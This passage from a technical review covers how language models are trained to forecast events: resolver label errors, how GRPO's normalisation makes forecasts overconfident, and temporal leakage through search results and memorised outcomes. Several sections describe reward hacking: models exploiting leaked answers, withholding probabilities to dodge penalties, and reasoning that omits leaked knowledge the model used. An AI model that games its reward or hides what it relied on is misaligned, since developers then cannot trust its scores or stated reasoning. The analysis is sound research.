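Bosse and colleagues offer the best measurement of the ordinary error rate, which is hard to infer from spectacular disputes. Their system resolved all 1,499 of its generated questions in January 2026, using three web-searching agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. A human expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand.

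The expert found that three of the 100 questions needed annulling. The system had missed two of these and had also given one false Yes and one false No, making four errors in total. After a standard adjustment for small samples, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system is wrong on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). In an earlier project, Paleka and colleagues also reported an error rate under 5% for a language model with search.

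Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system writes clearer questions than Metaculus, which has annulled roughly 8% of its questions. Their sample is too small to be sure of that, since the interval for their system's annulment rate includes 8%.

A clearer problem is that the resolver annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, whereas the expert's rate implies about 45. All five annulments came from the tie-breaking model. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. Like Kota's models, they also took a lack of news as evidence that an event hadn't happened. When asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, they found no news of it and got the answer wrong. A lack of news would be good evidence that the United States hadn't attacked Greenland, but additions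 to a sanctions list can go almost unreported.

These rates don't carry over to other systems. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their filters rated as almost certain to be resolvable, and their agents could search repeatedly. *Future-as-Label* used an older, smaller resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Turtel and colleagues report no error rate for it.

### What wrong labels teach the model

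Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, and the resolver records the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the question. A recorded Yes can then arise in two ways. Either the event happened and the resolver got it right, with probability *q*(1 − *e*), or it didn't happen and the resolver got it wrong, with probability (1 − *q*)*e*. Together these give the probability of a recorded Yes:

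*r* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*

The predictor's reward depends on the recorded answer. If *r* is the probability that the resolver records "yes" and the predictor reports *p*, its expected Brier score is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *r*. A proper scoring rule therefore still rewards the predictor for reporting its honest estimate of what the resolver will record, which may differ from what happened.

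With *q* = 2% and *e* = 5%, the best report is 6.8%, more than three times the true probability. Out of 1,000 such questions, 20 events happen and the resolver records 19 of them. It also records a false Yes for 49 of the 980 that don't happen. Of the 68 recorded Yes answers, 49 are therefore wrong. Rare events suffer most because there are so many non-events to mislabel:

| True probability | Best report when 5% of labels are wrong | Share of recorded Yes answers that are false |
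|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 30% | 32% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

The same thing happens to near-certain events, where a true 98% becomes 93.2%. A test set labelled by the same resolver would not reveal these errors, because 6.8% earns the best score there too.

Only two of the four errors that Bosse and colleagues' expert found were outright reversals. If 2% is closer to the real rate of flipped answers, the best forecast to report for an event with a 2% chance would be 3.9%, still almost double the true probability. This hardly matters for questions about everyday politics, but it matters a great deal for warnings of bank failures or epidemics.

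Purely random errors don't change the order of the forecasts as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so an event with a higher *q* still gets a higher *r*. Anyone who knows *e* can also undo the distortion, since *q* = (*r* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, build the correction into the score and allow separate rates for a false Yes and a false No. The method works unless the two rates add up to exactly 1, in which case the recorded answer contains no information about the event. When both rates equal *e*, the corrected score is

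((1 − *e*) × score for the recorded answer − *e* × score for the opposite answer) / (1 − 2*e*)

On average, this corrected score equals the Brier score against the true outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) relied on this property to score predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed related corrections for training on tasks with a pass-or-fail checker, and found that they improved the models' reasoning. *Future-as-Label* applies no such correction.

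These corrections require known error rates, but real error rates vary by question. If a resolver misses one in five of the events that get little press coverage and makes no other errors, events with a true probability of 50% will be recorded as happening 40% of the time when they are obscure and 50% of the time when they are famous. The predictor then learns to treat obscure events as less likely, which changes how it ranks events as well as the probabilities it assigns. More training data with the same errors reinforces this bias.

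A predictor can learn from the wording of questions which ones the resolver tends to get wrong, so the resolver's mistakes can do more than add noise. Turtel and colleagues argue that they only add noise, because the resolver never sees the forecasts.

### Discarding the unclear cases

The usual remedy is to keep only the questions that the resolver can settle confidently. When Kota kept only questions on which all three models agreed with high confidence, accuracy rose from 83% to 97.9%. But only 47% of the questions remained, and they were probably not a representative sample. The models had reached 93% accuracy on sports and 58% on companies, so a confidence filter will tend to keep match results and drop business news.

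Because non-events often go unreported, the filter can also raise the share of Yes answers. Suppose 30 of 100 questions have the answer Yes, and a resolver finds clear evidence for 90% of the Yes answers but only 60% of the No answers. It keeps 27 Yes and 42 No, so the share of Yes answers rises from 30% to 39% even though every label is correct. Turtel and colleagues don't report how many questions they discarded for *Future-as-Label* or what those questions were about.

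Filtering out ambiguous outcomes is most likely to remove half-finished deals and disputed victories. The predictor then isn't trained on these cases, even though they are often the ones people most want forecast.

### How much human work remains

When the passage of time supplies the labels, nobody has to mark each forecast or look up each answer. In that sense the labels "require no annotation", as Turtel and colleagues put it. But people still decide what counts as a Yes, either by writing the rules themselves or by writing the instructions from which a model drafts them. Paleka and colleagues, for example, reviewed generated questions by hand and used their comments to improve the instructions and filters. People also produce most of the evidence. A resolver that reads the news relies on reporters to find out what happened, and a weather station needs technicians.

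Someone must also check the resolver's answers to estimate its error rate. The hundred checks that Bosse and colleagues commissioned took about 22 hours and gave an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for that rate. Estimating a 5% error rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 checks, or about 400 hours of expert work. A developer would have to repeat at least part of that work after changing the resolver or the kind of question.

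## Turning outcomes into changes in the model

Once a question resolves, the developer has a forecast and an outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and must adjust the model's weights so that later forecasts score better. Reinforcing whichever forecast came closest, the obvious method, makes the model overconfident even with a proper scoring rule, so much of the work in this step goes into preventing this.

### Why honesty wins only on average

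If every label is correct, the expected Brier score from the previous section depends only on the event's true probability *q* and the forecast *p*:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, which makes the Brier score proper. For an event with a 70% chance, a report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 60% has 0.22, and reports of 50% and 90% both have 0.25.

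These differences are small compared with luck. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% beats one of 70% by 0.08, and if it doesn't, the 90% forecast loses by 0.32. The honest forecaster, who says 70%, gains 0.04 per question on average, but the standard deviation of that gain is 0.18. It takes about 84 resolved questions for the expected lead to be twice its standard error, which is the typical amount of luck left in the average. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 336, because halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed.

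A training run gets one outcome for each of several thousand different questions, not 84 outcomes for one question. Training works only if the habits that help the model on one question also help on similar ones.

### Imitating the forecasts that came closer

Halawi and colleagues trained their model on earlier model-written forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. To find these, they generated 16 forecasts for each question and date, using two language models, four prompts and two sets of news articles, for a total of 73,632. They warned that keeping only the forecasts that beat the crowd could make the model overconfident.

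An invented example shows why. The crowd gives an event a 70% chance, which is exactly right, and the model's attempts are spread evenly between 40% and 100%. If the event happens, every attempt above 70% beats the crowd, and those attempts average 85%. If it doesn't, every attempt below 70% beats the crowd, and those average 55%. The event happens 70% of the time, so over many such events the selected attempts average 76%. The model therefore learns to predict 76% when the correct probability is 70%, even though none of the attempts used better information than the crowd had.

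As precautions, Halawi and colleagues discarded attempts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training on it. In the invented case, this lowers the average forecast in the training examples from 76% to 71.5%. In the real data, 13,253 attempts remained, or 18% of the total, and they trained a version of GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000.

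The complete system scored 0.179 with the trained model and 0.186 without it, a modest gain given standard errors of about 0.003. Its forecasts were slightly too cautious, if anything. But the system averaged six forecasts, three of them from an untrained model, and averaging makes forecasts less extreme, so the trained model alone could still be overconfident. The precautions also require a human forecast for every question, which questions generated from news articles don't have. And a model that must stay within 15 points of the crowd can learn little about where the crowd is wrong.

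In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained a model without using crowd forecasts. Two of the three work at Lightning Rod Labs. They had a model forecast each Polymarket question twice, asking again up to four times if the second answer matched the first. This produced 9,427 pairs of differing forecasts. In each pair, they preferred the forecast closer to the outcome, so 4% ranked above 8% if the event did not happen. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model so that the preferred text in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other.

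They trained two 14-billion-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on 2,300 questions that resolved after the training questions. They also trained control models on the same pairs with the preference assigned at random, a check that *Future-as-Label* lacks.

| Brier score | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Trained on random preferences | 0.214 | 0.212 |
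| Trained on outcomes | 0.200 | 0.197 |

All of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from the outcomes, but about a third of Phi-4's appeared even with random preferences. The researchers suggest that Phi-4, which has an earlier knowledge cutoff, picked up recent facts from the news articles in the training examples.

Ranking has the same flaw as selection, though. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Its Brier score is slightly better in those cases and much worse in the others, but a ranking records only which forecast scored better. A model therefore wins the most comparisons by answering 100% for anything more likely than not. Turtel and colleagues say that the Brier score's squared error discourages overconfidence, but squaring an error doesn't change which of two forecasts is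 closer, so it doesn't change the pairs.

Their results contain a hint of this. The share of questions with very bad Brier scores, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 7.3% to 8.9% for Phi-4. The share with very good scores, below 0.05, rose much more, from 23% to 33% for DeepSeek and from 21% to 36% for Phi-4. The models' predictions had become more extreme, mostly in the right direction. The study doesn't report calibration error, so we can't tell how much of the added confidence was excessive.

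### Using the size of the error

Reinforcement learning can avoid the flaw because it uses how much better one forecast scored than another, not just which scored better. A developer doesn't need reinforcement learning for a model that outputs a probability directly. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that direct training on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less random variation. But a reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it gives a number, and the number depends on which words it happened to choose. The developer therefore samples several rollouts and makes the better ones more likely.

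Most of the forecasting studies use some form of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. The model answers the same question several times, and each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training then raises the probability of every word in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates for different questions similar in size.

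Suppose a model answers a question four times with 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the true probability is 70%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, averaging −0.1275. If it doesn't, they are −0.25, −0.36, −0.49 and −0.81, averaging −0.4775.

| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing |
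|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.1225 | +0.2275 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.0325 | +0.1175 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 70% | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.1175 | −0.3325 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by 70% and 30%. Without the division, the correct forecast of 70% gains most and the 90% forecast becomes less likely, whereas with the division the 90% forecast gains most.

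The division does this because the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, with a standard deviation of 0.21 compared with 0.088 when it does. Dividing by these numbers enlarges the modest gain from having said 90% more than it enlarges the heavy penalty. This can't happen on a single math question, because the right answer is the same every time and dividing all the advantages by one number leaves their order unchanged.

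Ye and colleagues derive the target that standard GRPO trains toward instead. With a large group, it trains the model as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. With the numbers above, 0.7/0.088 is 7.9 and 0.3/0.21 is 1.4, so the model is trained as if the event had an 85% chance.

The target also changes as the model's forecasts change. When all the forecasts lie close to some value *p*, the spread of the Brier rewards is roughly proportional to 1 − *p* if the event happens and to *p* if it doesn't. With those spreads, the formula gives a target whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the model already gives the correct 70%, its target is 84%. Once it reaches 84%, the target is 93%, and then 97%. The log score gives the same target. Forecasts drift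 unless the event's true probability is exactly 50%, and they drift towards zero if it is lower.

The distortion doesn't always look like overconfidence. A model that gives 20% to the same event gets a target of 37%, so for a while the division keeps its forecast below the true probability. Ye and colleagues note that when there are more than two possible outcomes, the division can also shift probability from one outcome to another.

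Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found the effect for yes-or-no events. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that could answer anything from 1% to 99%. Standard GRPO pushed the model's forecasts to 1% for every category below 50% and to 99% for every category above. The expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

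They then trained a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing one gene in a cell would strongly affect the activity of a given set of other genes. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without. The model got almost the same share of yes-or-no predictions right in both cases, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The standard run's score on held-out questions had started to fall early in training, but the researchers let the run continue to see where it would end. Stopping it earlier would probably have limited the damage.

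Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searches for its own news. With the log score as the reward, the Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. (These Brier scores sum the errors over all of a question's possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2.) With the Brier score as the reward, the gap was about the same, 0.763 against 0.673, but the division also produced 121 unusable answers instead of 3. Each unusable answer received the worst possible score, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. The log-score runs are clearer evidence of the division's effect because they had nearly equal numbers of unusable answers.

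Subtracting the group's average does not cause this harm. Bereket and Leskovec prove that in a group of *G* rollouts it multiplies every expected advantage by (*G* − 1)/*G*. With four rollouts, each expected advantage is three quarters of its true size, and their order stays the same. Dr. GRPO is the variant of GRPO that omits the division. PPO and RLOO, two older methods that also omit it, were about equally well calibrated in both Stanford experiments.

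Giving each rollout a single score is a crude way to train a model, since good and bad steps in the same reasoning get the same credit. It can still improve more than the final forecast. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the articles their forecaster had found before training and those it found afterward, and asked them to forecast from each set alone. Both did slightly better with the later set, by 0.011 and 0.012 on the Brier score, so the forecaster had learned to find more useful evidence. A larger gain, about 0.06, came from how the trained forecaster used the same articles.

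### A large run and its failures

In May 2025, before the Stanford study appeared, Turtel and colleagues ran into these problems when they trained the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 more that Lightning Rod's own system had generated. (The paper's conclusion gives the total as 100,000, with 90,000 of them generated.) In the reinforcement learning runs, the model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes let it memorise the outcomes.

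The researchers compared four training methods: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, DPO, and *ReMax*, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group's average. They tested the trained models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions and compared the results with the market's price at the time of each forecast and with o1, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models.

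| Forecaster | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| GRPO without division, larger set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, larger set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best version closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. It beat o1 by a margin that was just statistically significant, but it had the advantage of combining seven forecasts. GRPO without the division led o1 by nearly as much, but that lead was not significant. ReMax's improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 came with both more questions and the combining of forecasts, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

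A simulation used the same forecasts to bet, buying or selling one share on every question at the market price plus one cent for costs. The ReMax forecasts made $52 on $433 of stakes, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The forecasts therefore probably included information missing from the prices of undecided markets, although a simulation with single shares is weak evidence of how much money anyone could have made.

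Standard GRPO produced the overconfidence that the arithmetic predicts. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with the French president, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Neither percentage is strong evidence by itself, because a forecaster with good information should often give probabilities near 0% or 100%, and 7.9% may well be too few. The Stanford simulation is stronger evidence about the division because its true probabilities are known.

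Removing the division brought a different problem. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, as in an answer about the American footballer Patrick Mahomes, or left sentences unfinished. The reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't favour readable reasoning.

For the larger run, Turtel and colleagues therefore added "guardrails". An automatic scorer deducted reward for passages in other languages, gibberish and missing explanations, and could add reward for a good explanation. They also limited the length of answers and stopped training early if it went wrong. With these guardrails, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and nonsense became rarer but did not disappear.

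With such additions, the outcome no longer determines the whole reward. Ye and colleagues prove that penalties for badly formatted answers do not harm the training goal, provided the best possible forecaster can also satisfy every format check. This condition is plausible for a rule such as "give a number between 0 and 1". It is less certain for a bonus that depends on how good an explanation looks, because the most persuasive explanation does not always accompany the most accurate forecast.

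During training, Turtel and colleagues gave any answer without a usable probability a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. In testing, they scored such answers 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. If training had also used 0.25, a model that was often confidently wrong could have raised its reward by leaving out the probability.

### Whether the choice of score matters

All proper scores reward the same honest answer on average, but they differ in which mistakes they penalise most. The choice between them can matter because training stops long before the model is perfect. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues, now including the forecasting researchers Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, compared five scores as rewards for gpt-oss-120b.

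Besides the Brier and log scores, they tried three others. The *spherical score* is *p*/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from the *beta family*, in which two parameters set how much weight errors carry at each probability. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on probabilities around 50%. Beta(1,1) weights all probabilities equally and is equivalent to the Brier score.

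The training set had 7,076 news questions and the test set 965, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. In training, the model produced eight rollouts per question. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty would trade forecasting accuracy for similarity to that model. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Yes question a higher probability than a randomly chosen No question.

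| Reward | Brier | Log score | ECE | Ranking | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 74.1% | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 75.1% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 73.5% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 73.7% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 73.7% | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 72.5% | 663 |

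(Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model writes.) Training with each of the five rewards improved the model. The untrained model was a stronger starting point than the one in *Future-as-Label*, since 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes and always forecasting 27%, the rate in the training set, would have scored about 0.204.

The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score. But their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, and each condition in the table is a single training run. When the researchers trained with each of the two rewards three more times, changing only the random seed, the log reward did slightly better on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three runs with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the one separating the top four rewards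 in the table, so the order of those four is weak evidence of which reward is better.

Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score and twice the calibration error of the log reward. A plausible reason is that it gives an error near 10% less than a thousandth of the weight of an error near 50%, so a model gains almost nothing by distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Most of the questions resolved No, so many of the forecasts belong in that low range. But the result comes from one run, with settings that nobody tuned for Beta(8,8).

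The extra runs support a subtler difference between the Brier and log rewards. A statistical model developed by Satopää and others splits a forecaster's error into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), lack of information, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). By its estimate, Brier training gave the trained model more information, while log training left it with less noise and less bias. Noise matters less if you can ask the model several times. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. However, the median scores come from the original single runs, and the way the statistical model splits the error depends on assumptions about how forecasts are distributed.

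The conditions also used very different amounts of computation for the same number of training steps, because the longest answers were about seven times the length of the shortest. The extra length brought no visible benefit, since Beta(8,8) had the longest answers and the worst scores.

Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no floor, so Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when that outcome occurs. They prove that this limit makes the score no longer strictly proper. If an event's true chance is under 0.1%, the model does better by giving it a probability of zero. The gain is less than 0.001 per question, too small to notice in everyday forecasting, but a model can't learn from this reward to tell a risk of one in 2,000 from no risk.

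For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues had their model name an answer and state its confidence in it. If the reward were only the Brier score of that confidence, the model could earn a perfect score every time by naming an absurd answer and giving it 0%. Ye and colleagues, who reproduced this training for comparison, give the formula for the reward it uses. A right answer with stated confidence *u* earns 2 − (1 − *u*)², and a wrong one earns −*u*². If the answer has probability *c* of being right, the average reward is highest when *u* = *c*, where it equals *c* + *c*². This increases with *c*, so the model does best by naming the answer it finds most likely and reporting its real confidence.

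The plain Brier reward has become a common choice for yes-or-no questions, and the forecasting company Mantic uses it too. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe for the company's paid training service, which Turtel and colleagues used for their comparison of scores. The recipe trains a model on 1,024 prediction-market questions, with 32 forecasts for each, and tests it on 256 questions about later events. In the company's example runs, training lowered the Brier score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from 0.200 to 0.171 and that of GLM-5.3, another open model, from 0.205 to 0.153. Always forecasting the training set's rate of Yes answers scores 0.229.

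Progress was uneven. GLM-5.3 improved to 0.175 after 16 steps, slipped back to 0.194 after 48, and improved to 0.159 after 64, all on the same 256 questions. Qwen got worse between steps 64 and 96 before it recovered. A developer who picks the step with the best score is partly selecting for luck, and needs to test the chosen version on unused questions to find out how good it is.

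## When knowledge of the outcome leaks into training

A backtest is fast because the outcomes are already known, but this also means they can leak to the predictor. This temporal leakage makes a forecaster look better in a test than it is. In training, it also changes what the model learns, because the reward depends only on the final probability, not on how the model arrived at it.

Suppose a model answers a forecasting question eight times, and the event in question did happen. In six rollouts it predicts 70% from the evidence, which was the right probability at the time. In the other two it recalls the outcome, or reads it in a misdated article, and predicts 99%. The first six get a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better) and the other two get almost zero, so training reinforces the two that used the outcome and discourages the rest. If all eight rollouts use the outcome and predict 99%,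 they earn the same reward, so every group-relative advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

Chandak and colleagues' model got worse when they trained it on unfiltered questions, probably because the questions leaked their answers. It improved when they trained it on the same number of questions edited to remove the answers.

### Questions that give themselves away

In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher assembling a backtest of resolved questions in 2025 could have included this one with the answer No. The recorded answer could not have been Yes, because she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. A model that knows when the backtest was assembled can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example,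 call the problem *logical leakage*. The question would not have this flaw in a backtest assembled after April 2026, because either answer could have been recorded by then.

The same flaw can also reveal that the answer is Yes. Halawi and colleagues' test set included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Their collection ended in early 2024, when that question could have resolved only if the war had already begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another benchmark's questions were trivial for a similar reason.

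A model can learn to exploit this leak without reasoning about it. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen before 2036, and the right forecast for each is 40%. Five of the events have already happened, so those five questions have resolved Yes. The other 95 are still open, and the training set contains only the five. The model earns the highest reward by answering 100% whenever a deadline is far away.

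In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of the test set by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they assembled it. They also had OpenAI's o3 model flag test questions whose news articles contained later information. They describe both precautions only for the test set, so the reported scores are better protected from leaks than the training, which may have partly rewarded the wrong habits.

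### Search results written or ranked with hindsight

A predictor usually needs recent news, and the easiest way to supply it is through a search engine with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

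Even a correctly dated page can hint at later events through its rank in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. The first result was misdated, and the second explained how the Electoral College chooses the US president. That article became relevant to the date only after 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine to prove that hindsight moved these pages up, but a comparison search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date.

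El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they ran searches limited to dates before the question opened and had a language model rate about 100 pages for leaked information.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
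| gives strong evidence from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| directly reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which gave away the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

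El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it saw only pages without later information, about the same as with no pages at all. Its score was 0.108 when it saw the pages with strong or direct leaks, which averaged fewer than five per question. No training run described so far has produced as large an improvement on yes-or-no questions. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked. The same model also judged the pages and made the forecasts. Still, a predictor that runs its own searches during training could get more reward by learning to find such pages than by learning to forecast.

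### What the model already knows

A model's weights can also encode the outcome, so developers usually choose events from after its knowledge cutoff. But companies publish that date to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. The cutoff may describe only the original training text, while examples and ratings the company collected afterwards contain more recent news.

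OpenAI gave October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of its GPT-4o model from August 2024. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer identified none. When they told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting in San Francisco on 15 November. They caution that the answer could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit the month before.

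Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for the dates at which accuracy suddenly fell. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024 and the model itself gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. Even after an early drop, a model may already know the outcomes of some questions, because it can know the biggest stories from a period while knowing little of the other news. The true cutoff can also be later than the stated one. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a stated cutoff of about May 2025 and an independent estimate of July 2025.

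The release date is a firmer limit, because a model whose weights no longer change can't learn about later events. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have no official knowledge cutoff but were released in April 2025, so Chandak and colleagues tested them only on events from May to August 2025. Their training questions, however, resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, so the models could already have known some of the answers.

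Two of Lightning Rod's studies also have training questions that are more exposed to leakage than their test questions. All the training questions in *Future-as-Label* have cutoffs before the release of its Qwen3 model, and some of the test questions may also have resolved before then. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it had memorized little. In the supply-chain study, roughly two thirds of the training questions concern months before the stated knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, while the test began in October 2025, well after that cutoff. The model is unlikely to have memorized an obscure monthly index, but it may well have learned about the strikes and port closures that moved the index.

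In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to ignore what they had learned about outcomes only partly worked. They told nine models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. The models then forecast 201 questions whose answers they had probably seen in training and up to 276 that resolved after all their knowledge cutoffs. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it removed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

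Later questions might be harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Perhaps DeepSeek remembered background news rather than the answers, but the instruction prohibited using either.

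Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the answers from models trained to reason didn't mention later events. Yet the gap between the two sets was larger for those models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). A developer who deletes rollouts that mention later events will therefore keep many that benefited from knowing about them.

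### How training itself brings in the news

A model that knows none of the outcomes when training starts still learns about them from its rewards. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" After training on the first question, the model is more likely to name the election winner, and the second question becomes much easier because that person must first have won the nomination.

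Training on questions in order of resolution prevents that mistake but creates another. A question asked in January might resolve in June. The model is given only articles published up to January, but by the time it reaches the question, training has already updated its weights on events that resolved between January and May. It is therefore rewarded for a five-month forecast while in effect looking only a few weeks ahead. Paleka and colleagues conclude that ordering by resolution date teaches a model to predict over short horizons. Ordering by forecast date brings back the original problem, because the model would learn the June outcome before it forecasts an event in March.

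How much a model learns about the world this way depends on the training. The reward for a single yes-or-no question contains very little information, but repeating the question adds more, so Turtel and colleagues used each question only once in their reinforcement learning runs. News articles in the training examples may also add information, which could be why Phi-4 improved even when trained on random preferences.

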